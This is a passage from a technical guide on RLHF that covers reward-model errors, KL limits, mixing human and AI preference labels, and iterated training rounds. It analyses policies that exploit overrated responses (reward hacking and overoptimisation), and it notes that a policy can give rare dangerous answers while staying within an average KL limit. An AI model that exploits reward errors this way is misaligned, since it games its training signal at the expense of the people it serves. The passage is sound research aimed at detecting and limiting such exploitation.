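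Other reward model errors can help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, and the mediocre response gains weight at a rate of 0.28 and the best one at 0.016. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

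The most harmful error is a high score for a bad response, because the policy learns to exploit it. A middling score for a bad response can also do harm if the response is common, because the policy may get stuck producing it. Rubrics that give partial credit carry this risk. Shang and colleagues trained a small model on prompts with two formatting constraints and gave half a point for each constraint met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, while a reward given only for meeting both could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward worked.

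The researchers also built a new accuracy measure for reward models that ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected responses all score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple policy. It is useful for deciding which errors to look for, but it isn't a good enough basis for approving a reward model without a trial.

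### Choosing a limit

Neither the bounds nor accuracy can set the limit, so a developer has to measure true reward as the policy moves. The following procedure does this with human judgments and needs no gold model.

1. Score several thousand responses from the reference policy and read the highest-scoring ones. If a few scores stand far above the rest and don't deserve to, clip the scores.
2. Try best-of-n sampling with n = 4, 16, 64 and 256, and have people compare the winners with ordinary responses. This needs no training. If people's preference for the winners is already fading by n = 256, improve the reward model first.
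3. Start reinforcement learning and save the policy at roughly equal steps of √KL.
4. At each saved point, have people compare a few hundred responses with the reference policy's, and check whether the new responses are correct.
5. Continue until the win rate clearly falls or the planned training ends. Keep the earliest saved policy whose win rate is within the margin of error of the best.
6. Use its KL divergence as the limit for similar runs. Measure again after any change to the reward model, the policy, the prompts or the training method.

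Estimates of the KL divergence have to use fresh prompts that resemble real use. Many training programs clip the log-ratio of each response to keep learning stable, and Tang and colleagues point out that the resulting error in the estimate does not shrink with more data. If the program clips at 5, a response with a log-ratio of 12 counts as 5, and the policy looks closer to the reference policy than it is. Tang and colleagues also show that more responses per prompt cannot make up for too few prompts.

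The fitted curve is useful for smoothing between measured points but unreliable beyond them, so fitting it to two early points to save labels can badly misplace the peak. Suppose people prefer the policy's responses 68% of the time at d = 2 and 73% of the time at d = 4. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these win rates to reward differences of 0.75 and 0.99, and the fitted curve peaks at about 32 nats. With 400 comparisons per point, the margin of error is more than 4 percentage points. If the second win rate were 70% or 76%, both within that margin, the calculated peak would be at 13 or 195 nats, respectively.

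A limit chosen this way protects only against errors the evaluators notice, so it does not protect against biases they share with the reward model. The limit also applies to an average over prompts, so the policy can stay within it while changing a lot on a few prompts. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, the policy now always gives a dangerous answer that the reference policy gave one time in 10,000. This adds only 0.009 nats to the average KL divergence, and a few hundred comparisons would probably include no such prompt.

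## Setting the share of human labels

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to pool them and train one reward model on both. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries. People preferred summaries from the policy trained with this reward model to the reference policy's 71% of the time, against 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone (61% and 67% after adjusting for length). The gap between 71% and 74% is not statistically significant, and people who compared the two policies directly liked them about equally.

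### Why pooling leaves a bias in place

Suppose again that response A is better than B by half a point, and that the judge's bias toward length adds a full point to B. People then pick A 62% of the time and the judge picks it 38% of the time. If a share s of the labels comes from people, the pooled labels favour A with probability

0.62s + 0.38(1 − s)

With a human share of 20%, 43% of the labels prefer A, and the reward model scores B 0.29 points higher than A. A should score 0.5 points higher than B, so about 80% of the one-point bias remains. The reward model scores A higher only if people supply more than half of the labels. Buying more labels of both kinds in the same proportion does not reduce the bias.

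### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Human labels are more useful if the developer uses them to measure the judge's error. This requires some comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled.

Suppose the judge labels 100,000 comparisons like the one between A and B, and people label a random 1,000 of them. On those 1,000, people pick A 62% of the time and the judge picks it 38% of the time, so the judge's bias is 24 points. Adding 24 points to the judge's 38% for the full set gives the correct figure, 62%. The margin of error on the bias is about 4 points if the person and the judge choose independently on each pair, and only more human labels can reduce it. After this correction, accuracy depends mainly on the number of human labels, whereas under pooling it depends on their share.

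The same subtraction works on the loss that trains a reward model or a policy:

corrected loss = (average loss on the AI labels) + (average of [loss with the human label − loss with the AI label] on the comparisons with both)

With the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in square brackets is zero when the two labels agree. When they disagree, it equals −d, where d is how much higher the model scores the person's choice than the other response. Each disagreement therefore pushes the model towards the person's choice equally hard, however large d already is.

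Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply this correction to image generators and prove that the corrected loss is right on average, however bad the judge is. They also describe it in terms of training targets. A comparison without a human label keeps the judge's label, 0 or 1. A comparison with one gets the target

AI label + (all comparisons / human-labelled comparisons) · (human label − AI label)

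If people have labelled one comparison in ten, and the person chose 1 and the judge 0 on one of these, the target is 10. No probability can reach 10, so the loss on that comparison keeps falling as the lead grows. To remove the judge's bias, the correction has to spread to similar comparisons that nobody checked. Pham and colleagues expect this to happen when the models are smooth enough. A model that memorises single comparisons would instead give a few of them extremely large leads and leave the bias in the rest.

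The proof requires the human-labelled comparisons to be representative of the rest, and Pham and colleagues note that they often pick these comparisons uniformly at random. Another of their results assumes that the judge and the policy were trained on different data. A developer should therefore avoid tuning the judge's prompt on the same human labels that later correct it, because the judge would look more accurate on those comparisons than it is on the rest.

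### Human labels from an older policy

Often the human comparisons come from another model or an earlier policy. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, extend the correction to this case. They work with DPO and multiply each human-labelled comparison's correction by a *density-ratio weight*:

w = (π_AI(A | x) / π_H(A | x)) · (π_AI(B | x) / π_H(B | x))

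Here π_AI is the policy that generated the responses the judge labelled, and π_H is the policy that generated the responses people labelled. If A and B are each twice as likely under π_AI as under π_H, the comparison between them has a weight of four.

Weighting human labels to account for a change in policy reduces their effective number by an amount that is easy to underestimate. By the usual rule for weighted samples, n weighted labels are equivalent to about n divided by the average squared weight. For a pair of responses, this average is (1 + χ²)², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the one that produced the responses. For best-of-4 sampling, 1 + χ² can be as high as 2.3, so 1,000 comparisons of the reference policy's responses may be equivalent to only about 190 unweighted comparisons. For best-of-16, they may be equivalent to only about 15. Weighting can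 make labels from a slightly older policy usable, but after much training it is better to collect new ones.

### What the error bound implies about the human share

Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's:

shortfall = O( (1 / (βε)) · [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖ ] )

N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of human labels, and ν is the disagreement rate. The number v measures how flexible the class of possible policies is, β is the weight on the KL penalty, and ‖ŵ − w‖ is the error in the estimated weights. The first term comes from having too few AI labels, the second comes from having too few human labels to correct them, and the third disappears if the developer knows both policies' probabilities.

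The first two terms are equal when

n = ν · N

With a judge whose disagreement rate is 10%, 100,000 AI labels would require 10,000 human labels. At a rate of 25%, they would require 25,000. With far fewer human labels, the second term dominates and adding AI labels hardly helps.

This rule gives approximate proportions rather than exact numbers, because the O notation omits constants that may differ between the terms. If the second term's constant is twice the first's, balancing the terms takes four times as many human labels as it would if the constants were equal. The rule also doesn't account for prices.

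The bound also assumes coverage, meaning that every response that matters has a probability of at least ε under the reference policy, and that the weights stay above ε. A language model gives almost any particular paragraph a probability far below one in a billion, so 1/ε is enormous and the bound cannot give a usable number of labels. If the human-labelled comparisons contain nothing like what the trained policy writes, the correction has no relevant data for those responses.

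### What the debiasing experiments tested

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues started with comparisons whose labels they treated as true. They reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad judge, then restored the true labels on 20% of the comparisons. They trained one policy on the pooled labels, one with the corrected loss, and one on true labels throughout. In the first task, a small model had to write positive continuations of movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier compared them with the reference policy's.

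| Task and source of the AI labels | Pooled | Debiased | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak language model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These win rates are comparable only within a row, because the opponents and evaluators differ between rows. Debiasing closes 77% of the win-rate gap between pooled and true labels in the first row, about 90% in the next two and 60% in the last.

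The first three rows do not test the problem debiasing is meant to solve, because random flips do not favour any kind of response. In the review task, GPT-4o mini also supplied the "human" labels. The last row is more realistic because the errors came from a 1.7-billion-parameter model used as the judge, but a 30-billion-parameter model stood in for the human and also evaluated the results.

Xia and colleagues' second method estimates preference probabilities directly. They tested it on summaries, with one language model as the judge and another standing in for the person. The method raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, which closed only about a fifth of the gap to the 84.3% achieved with true labels.

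The main comparisons also omit an obvious baseline, a policy trained on the 20% of true labels alone, so the results show that debiasing works better than pooling but not that adding the AI labels improved the policy.

### How much one human label is worth

The value of the AI labels is easier to calculate when the goal is a single number, such as the rate at which people prefer the policy's responses to the reference policy's. Statisticians call the method *prediction-powered inference*. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a version that can be written as

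estimate = H̄ + λ · (Ḡ_N − Ḡ_n)

H̄ is the win rate according to people on n comparisons, Ḡ_n is the win rate according to the judge on the same comparisons, and Ḡ_N is the win rate according to the judge on N other comparisons. The estimate is the full subtraction described above when λ = 1 and ignores the judge when λ = 0. It is right on average for any fixed λ.

If AI labels are unlimited, the best λ reduces the variance from Var(H)/n to

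Var(H) · (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between a person's label and the judge's. Each human label is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better when the labels are binary and the human-labelled items are a random sample.

When the win rate is near 50% and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ = 1 − 2ν. Since 1 − (1 − 2ν)² = 4ν(1 − ν), each human label counts for at most

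1 / (4ν(1 − ν))

labels. This comes to 5.3 at a disagreement rate of 5%, 2.8 at 10%, 1.33 at 25% and 1.04 at 40%. If all the judge's errors go one way, the value is slightly higher, for example 3.0 at 10%.

The choice of λ matters for weak judges. Full subtraction gives only 1/(4ν), which is 1 at a disagreement rate of 25%. A developer who uses full subtraction with such a judge gains nothing from unlimited free AI labels. With a worse judge, the corrected estimate is noisier than one based on the human labels alone.

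By this calculation, a judge that flips 40% of labels adds about 4% to the value of the human labels when estimating a win rate. Training a policy is a different problem, but the debiased policies in the experiments with 40% flips may have succeeded mostly because of the true labels.

According to the bound, which omits constants, n human labels combined with a judge whose disagreement rate is ν do as well as n/ν human labels alone. At a disagreement rate of 10%, each human label would therefore seem to count for ten. For a win rate, the exact figure is 2.8, which gives a sense of the missing constants.

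Noise in human labels also limits how much each label can count for. If two people agree on 75% of comparisons, roughly as they do on summaries, and their errors are random and independent, each errs about 15% of the time. Even a judge that never erred would then disagree with a given person about 15% of the time, and each human label would count for at most two.

### Spending $10,000

AI labels also cost something, so the developer has to divide a budget. With N AI labels instead of an unlimited number, n human labels are worth

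n / (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

Suppose a human label costs $1 and an AI label $0.01. The table gives the number of human labels that would estimate a win rate near 50% equally well. It leaves out the cost of AI labels for the human-labelled comparisons, which is at most $100.

| Human labels | AI labels | Worth at ν = 5% | Worth at ν = 10% | Worth at ν = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
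| 9,500 | 50,000 | 29,800 | 20,600 | 12,000 |
| 9,000 | 100,000 | 35,000 | 21,800 | 11,700 |
| 8,000 | 200,000 | 36,200 | 20,800 | 10,500 |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 25,300 | 13,600 | 6,600 |
| 1,000 | 900,000 | 5,200 | 2,800 | 1,300 |

A mix of 9,000 human and 100,000 AI labels is worth more than twice as much as 10,000 human labels if the AI judge disagrees with people 10% of the time, but only 17% more if it disagrees 25% of the time. Above a disagreement rate of about 33%, the mix is worse than spending the whole budget on human labels. In the last row, 1,000 human labels and nearly a million AI labels are worth about half as much as 10,000 human labels, even with a disagreement rate of only 5%.

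Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of items to send to people when the estimate uses full subtraction:

human share = √( (AI price / human price) · MSE / (Var(H) − MSE) )

MSE is the average squared difference between the two labels, which for binary labels is the disagreement rate. Var(H) is ¼ when the win rate is 50%. At the prices above, the best share of human labels is 5% when the disagreement rate is 5%, 8% when it is 10%, and 20% when it is 20%. When it is 25%, the developer should have people label everything.

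The best share of human labels depends heavily on how much they cost relative to AI labels. In 2023, Lee and colleagues put the cost of comparing two summaries at $0.67 for a person and $0.06 for GPT-4, which judged each pair in both orders. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 for a person to label a short TikTok comment and $0.001 for GPT-5.2. The tasks are different, but the ratio of human to AI prices rose from about 11 to about 80. For a judge with a disagreement rate of 10%, the best human share is 24% at the first ratio and 9% at the second.

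The share of the budget spent on human labels moves the other way, rising from 73% to 88%. When AI labels become cheaper, it is worth buying many more of them, but most of the budget should still go to human labels, which remain scarce.

### The factor-of-two limit

All of these figures are for a win rate near 50%. As the policy improves, AI labels become less useful. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the policy succeeds, then ρ² is at most ½. Adding AI labels, however many, then makes each human label worth at most two human labels used alone.

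If a judge is right 90% of the time on good and bad responses alike, and half of the policy's responses are good, each human label counts as 2.8 labels. The limit doesn't apply here because the judge's 90% is above the policy's 50%. If the policy improves until 90% of its responses are good, then out of every 100 responses the judge correctly rejects 9 of the 10 bad ones and wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 good ones. Half of its rejections are now mistakes, and each human label counts as only 1.64 labels.

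A judge can agree with people often and still be useless. If 90% of responses are good, a judge that approves 90% of them at random will agree with people 82% of the time and have no average bias, but its verdicts will have zero correlation with theirs. When the success rate is far from 50%, the developer should therefore measure the correlation rather than rely on the disagreement rate.

In experiments with the leading models of 2024, Dorner and colleagues found factors above two only when a strong judge assessed a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with expert judgments, GPT-4's labels nearly doubled the value of the expert labels for some models but never fully doubled it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Today's judges are much stronger, but so are the policies, and the theorem depends on how strong the judge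 is relative to the policy.

The limit doesn't hold when judging is much easier than answering, as when the judge has the correct answer. It also assumes that people label a random sample, so choosing the items more cleverly might improve on it.

### Which comparisons people should label

People should spend more of their time on comparisons where the judge is close to guessing than on those where it is reliable. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best probability of asking a person for a label is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on the item, up to a maximum of 1. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer divides each correction by the probability that a person was asked.

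Suppose the judge errs on 2% of easy comparisons and 42% of hard ones, and a fifth of all comparisons are hard. The average disagreement rate is then 10%. Under the rule, a hard comparison is 4.6 times as likely as an easy one to be sent to a person, so hard comparisons take up just over half of the human labels. This reduces the variance of the correction by 41%, as much as having 1.7 times as many human labels would.

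To choose which items people should label, the developer must know where the judge errs before paying people to find out. Angelopoulos and colleagues identify this cold-start problem and judges' poor estimates of their own uncertainty as the main practical difficulties. Errors among the "easy" items can also have a large effect on the estimate. If an easy item has a 5% chance of being checked by a person, a mistake found there counts twenty times. If that chance were zero, the bias on such items would go undetected.

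In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose which comparisons humans label by the predicted effect on the reward model. They collected both human and AI labels for 10,000 comparisons, trained reward models on different mixtures, and fitted a model that predicts how well a given mixture will do. Their router, HyPER, picks the mixture predicted to do best. Reward models trained on it scored 7 to 13% better on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy, than those trained on either kind of label alone. The advantage was 2 to 3% when the reward models picked the best of several responses. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because ranking accuracy poorly predicts how well the final policy performs. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns.

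*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) routes each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a person, depending on how uncertain its label is. The method guarantees, with high probability, that the rate of wrong labels stays below a chosen level, and it cut labelling costs by 78.5% in tests. Even with this guarantee, a reward model trained on the labels could learn to prefer longer responses if the wrong labels all favour them.

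### The claim that 6 to 7% is enough

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports reaching the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human effort. A language model first labels every comparison, and a reward model is trained on these labels. The method then reverses labels that the reward model's scores strongly contradict, and asks for human labels where the contradiction is milder. For the next iteration, it repeats each human label four times in the training data, drops the most doubtful AI labels, and retrains the reward model.

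GPT-4o's initial labels agreed with the "human" labels 74.7% of the time on dialogue and 78.8% on summaries. Agreement then rose to 89.6% and 88.0%. Policies trained on the resulting labels beat the reference policy 58.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.3% on summaries, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% for policies trained on all the "human" labels.

Xu and colleagues took the labels for this experiment from two public datasets rather than collecting new ones. They cleaned the labels first because, they said, the datasets contain many annotation errors. To do this, they trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed every label that it contradicted, which was 25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries. The cleaned labels did produce better policies, but the cleaning used 100% of the human labels.

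It also made the task easier, because labels that one reward model has brought into line with its own scores are easier for another to learn. Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained on human labels from the same two sources, agreed with held-out human labels only 72 to 79% of the time, so accuracies near 90% are weak evidence of how well a model predicts raw human judgments. The final win rates were based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments, not people's. The 6 to 7% figure may hold for careful experts who rarely err, but nobody has shown that it holds for ordinary annotators.

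In a more useful control experiment, Xu and colleagues added the targeted human labels without repeating them or dropping doubtful AI labels. Accuracy on dialogue rose from 75.0% to 75.8% after five iterations, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Even well-chosen human labels have little effect on training when they are a small share of a large pool.

The method can also miss systematic errors. It selects labels that are unlikely under the reward model, which helps it catch random mistakes. But if the reward model has learned the judge's bias toward length, the biased labels will seem likely and look like easy cases. Xu and colleagues do have people check a few of the easy cases, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data, which is enough to notice a gross misunderstanding but probably not a moderate bias.

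### When selection exposes a bias

Choosing which comparisons the judge labels can also bias the reward model. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, point out that a judge's errors may cancel out over one set of comparisons but not over another. For example, a judge might favour long answers to programming questions and short answers to personal ones, but have no length bias on average. If a selection rule picks mostly programming questions, the reward model learns to favour long answers.

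NAOD models the judge's preference as the human reward difference plus a deviation specific to that judge, and estimates both together. It gives the judge the comparisons that are most informative about the human reward after accounting for the deviation, and gives more weight to errors that would change the policy. People label a separate sample.

Du and colleagues tested it on archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They used 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. They measured regret, the loss from using the policy implied by the learned reward instead of the one implied by a reward fitted to a large set of human votes.

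| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Agreement with held-out human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Highest entropy (most uncertain) | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same design, ignoring the judge's deviation | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD had 29% less regret than the matched design that ignores the deviation. But it agreed with people's votes only 0.05 percentage points more often than random selection did, so the practical benefit is uncertain. Using entropy to pick the most uncertain comparisons for the judge, a standard rule in active learning, left the reward worse than collecting no new labels. The biased judge labelled those comparisons, so this result doesn't contradict the advice to send uncertain items to people.

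NAOD also requires an estimate of the pattern of the judge's deviations, which Du and colleagues learned from 8,575 earlier comparisons that had both kinds of label. In simulations with too little of this earlier data, the simpler design did better.

Human labels can also improve the judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open models as judges on a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on human labels to read the judges' internal activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of surface features such as length. An improvement that large would make the AI labels much more valuable, but it depends on the data. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the classifier reached 63.1%, while averaging the judge's verdicts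 over both answer orders reached 61.6%.

### Setting a minimum

For a win rate near 50%, a margin of error m requires about 1/m² human labels without a judge. With plenty of AI labels, it requires

n = 4ν(1 − ν) / m²

A developer can build a minimum from this formula as follows.

1. List the types of task on which the judge might err differently, such as programming, medical questions and refusals, and choose a margin of error for each.
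2. For each type, measure the disagreement rate on 200 random pairs of the current policy's responses and add its margin of error, because a judge that looks good by luck would lead to too small a sample.
3. Put this cautious rate into the formula. A measured rate of 15% on 200 pairs has a margin of 5 points, so use 20%. For a margin of 3 points, this gives about 710 human labels. Ten types of task would then need about 7,100.
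4. Choose these comparisons at random within each type. Spend any remaining money for people on comparisons where the judge seems unreliable, and record the probability of selecting each one so that the correction can use it.
5. Buy AI labels until they outnumber the human ones by ten or twenty to one. At a disagreement rate of 10%, each human label counts for 2.4 at ten to one, 2.6 at twenty to one and never more than 2.8.
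6. Before relying on the minimum for training, fit the reward model with half of the human labels and then with all of them. If accuracy on separate human labels is still rising clearly, collect more. The formula covers one average per task, and a reward model has to get many finer distinctions right.

The 200 pilot pairs can count towards the minimum if the developer does not use them to adjust the judge. The labels for the check in the last step have to be separate from all the others.

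Setting a number of human labels for each task and each policy is safer than fixing their share of the total, because the precision of the correction depends mainly on the number of human labels. A 5% share is 500 human labels out of 10,000, but 50,000 out of a million. Five hundred may be too few for even one type of task, and 50,000 may be far more than the developer needs. In experiments by Du and colleagues, budgets with the same ratio of human to AI labels produced quite different gains. The best share also changes with prices and the quality of the judge, much as the best share of real data in model-based reinforcement learning changes with the dynamics model.

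A ratio also doesn't specify which tasks and kinds of answers the human labels cover. A developer can have a million labels, 5% of them human, and still have no human labels for a task added last month or for a kind of answer the policy has recently learned to write.

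## Repeating the cycle of labelling and training

Each round of training changes what the policy writes, so labels that covered its responses in one round may not cover its responses in the next. Whether fresh labels help depends largely on where they come from.

### What another round can repair

In the earlier example, the reward model overrates one rare kind of response by five points. About two in 1,000 pairs from the reference policy contain such a response, but after training at β = 1, about 240 in 1,000 pairs from the trained policy do. People who label those pairs won't favour these responses, so the reward model retrained on their labels will stop overrating them.

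Too much training can hide the error again. At β = 0.5, the overrated kind makes up 96% of responses, so only 8% of pairs compare it with another kind. Pairing each new response with one from the reference policy raises that figure to 96%. If a policy has moved far from the reference policy, some of the labelling budget should go to these pairs.

Repeating the cycle does not correct errors in the labels, such as an AI judge's consistent bias towards long answers. The bias may grow if the developer builds each judge from the latest policy or trains it on an earlier judge's labels.

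### A toy model of growing bias

The following recursion illustrates how a bias might grow. It is a toy model, not a published result.

next bias = (1 − h) · a · bias + b

In this model, the bias is the number of undeserved points that the labels give to, say, long answers. The developer pools AI labels with human labels, which are assumed to have no bias, and h is the human share. A bias in the AI labels grows by a factor a, the amplification, as it passes through the reward model, the policy and the next judge. Each round also adds a new bias b.

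The bias stays bounded only if (1 − h) · a is below 1, which means

h > 1 − 1/a

If a is 1.2, the human share has to exceed 17%. At a share of 30%, each round keeps 0.84 of the old bias, and the total bias settles at b/(1 − 0.84), or 6.25b. The table starts from zero bias and uses a = 1.2.

| Human share | Bias after 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4b | 26b | grows without limit |
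| 10% | 4.5b | 14b | grows without limit |
| 20% | 3.8b | 8.4b | 25b |
| 30% | 3.1b | 5.2b | 6.25b |
| 50% | 2.2b | 2.5b | 2.5b |

After four rounds, a loop with 10% human labels looks much like one with 20%, although the bias stays bounded only at 20%. A few good rounds are therefore weak evidence that the bias will stay bounded over many. A share of human labels just above the threshold for bounded bias is also a poor target, because the bias can still become very large before it settles.

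If a is below 1, the bias stays bounded even without human labels. At a = 0.8, for example, it settles at 5b. The value of a matters more than anything else in the model, and it probably differs between training methods. The model also assumes that the developer simply pools human and AI labels. A developer who instead uses the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it can remove more than the share h.

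### Fresh human labels in practice

Christiano and colleagues were already collecting comparisons throughout training in 2017. Anthropic used repeated rounds for its assistant in 2022 because, according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, its reward models had too little data on high-scoring responses and were unreliable on them. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes the now-standard loop, in which the developer adds each round's human labels to all the earlier ones and trains the next reward model on the whole set. It lists Claude and the Llama models as systems that have used this loop.

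The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers running RLHF in production keep updating the preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models. But some recent recipes use no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained its policy against an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters, using only the prompts from a public preference dataset and subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's score. This is much cheaper, but any error in the borrowed reward model remains for the whole run.

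### Keeping old labels or replacing them

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares several ways to run the cycle over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion stood in for the human labellers. Each round added the gold model's labels for responses to 1,000 prompts.

Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, especially when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from the reference policy. Training it on a sample from all rounds, no larger than a single round's data, worked only slightly better than using the newest labels alone. Most of the benefit of keeping all the labels therefore seems to come from having more of them, four times as many by the fourth round, rather than from mixing old and new.

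All of these versions improved on a single round. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's policy had a negative gold score, while the fourth round's policies stayed above zero. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not clearly help at the smaller size, but at the larger size it did nearly as well as pooling the labels.

Restarting each round from the reference policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, even though the reward model had improved. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. However, restarting from the reference policy discards what the policy has learned and limits how much it can improve in one round.

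Research on generative models gives another reason to keep old data. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lose information about the original data, which is known as model collapse. The simplest case is a model that learns only an average. In the first round it estimates the average from n real measurements with variance s². In each later round it draws n artificial measurements around its latest estimate. If it replaces the old data every time, the errors pile up:

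variance after T rounds = T · s²/n

If it keeps all the data, each new batch is a smaller part of the total:

variance after T rounds = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²) · s²/n

After 20 rounds, the variance is 20 times s²/n if each round's data replace the earlier data, and 1.6 times s²/n if they are added to it. With accumulation, the variance never exceeds 1.65 times s²/n, however many rounds are run. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar difference for linear regression in 2024.

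This reasoning only partly applies to preference labels. In model collapse, the text is the training target, so model-generated text displaces real text. In RLHF, the policy's responses are also model-generated, but a person's judgement of them adds new information about the true reward. Replacing the last round's human labels with new ones therefore wastes data but does not cause collapse. With AI labels, keeping those from earlier rounds and adding new ones reduces random errors but not the judge's consistent bias.

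Keeping all the labels from earlier rounds can also dilute the human ones. Suppose a developer collects 5,000 human labels in the first round only and 20,000 AI labels in every round. The human share falls from 20% in the first round to 11% in the second and 6% in the fourth. In the toy model with a = 1.2, the loop is stable in the first round and unstable from the second. It is safer to keep all the human labels and either relabel the old AI comparisons with the current judge or drop them.

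### Reweighting old labels

Instead of collecting new labels, a developer can more cheaply retrain the reward model on the labels it already has. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model too simple to be accurate on every response will best fit the responses in its training data. When the policy changes, a different fit would be better, and more labels on the old kind of response will not produce it. They therefore weight the old comparisons with the density ratios that Xia and colleagues use to correct AI labels, so that a comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely to write its two responses. They retrain the reward model with these weights, continue training the policy, and repeat.

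In summarization with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% for standard PPO to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

However, the weights may contribute little to this. Exact weights would leave very few effective labels, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. A comparison that has become a million times as likely then counts for at most 1.014 times as much as before. They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a test with one random seed, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, moving the KL reference alone raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from the new reference. Some of the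 rest may come simply from fitting a second reward model, whose random errors would differ from those the policy had learned to exploit.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during training, again without new labels. Such methods make better use of old judgements, but they have none to reuse if the policy has learned to write something that nobody has compared.

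### Alignment collapse with correct labels

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that repeated rounds can go wrong even if every label is correct. A response earns a score now, but it also affects the policy's future scores because it becomes training data for the next reward model. Standard training takes only the current score into account.

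They treat the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the policy's labelled outputs. The full gradient of the policy's objective then has two parts:

full gradient = standard policy gradient + parameter-steering gradient

The second part measures how a change in the policy alters the reward model's parameters, and how those changes alter the policy's average score. Including it is equivalent to training on a different reward:

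r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here g is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would have to move to raise the policy's average score. I(x, y) is an *influence function*, which gives the movement of those parameters if response y had slightly more weight in the training data. Computing it exactly means inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter, so Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation. For a reward model trained on scores with squared error, the added term becomes

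correction = −(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

where U is the true reward and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training changes this response's score. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by 2 points, ‖∇r‖² is 4, and the developer gives the correction a weight of 0.1. The response then loses 0.8 points. A response that the reward model underrates by 2 points gains 0.8.

Without the correction, the policy moves towards overrated responses. Retraining lowers their scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other responses that the reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*. A small reward model is especially vulnerable, because fixing its predictions in one region can make them less accurate in another.

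The derivation does not show whether looking ahead makes a policy better aligned. A policy trained with the full gradient still maximises learned reward, but it uses the reward model as it will be after retraining rather than before. Gauthier and colleagues analyse a bad equilibrium of standard training for linear reward models, and the rest of their evidence is experimental. The derivation also assumes that the reward model has a single best fit. This assumption failed at all 81 points they checked in their own neural network, although the approximate correction mostly pointed in the same direction as the more exact one.

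#### The neural-network test

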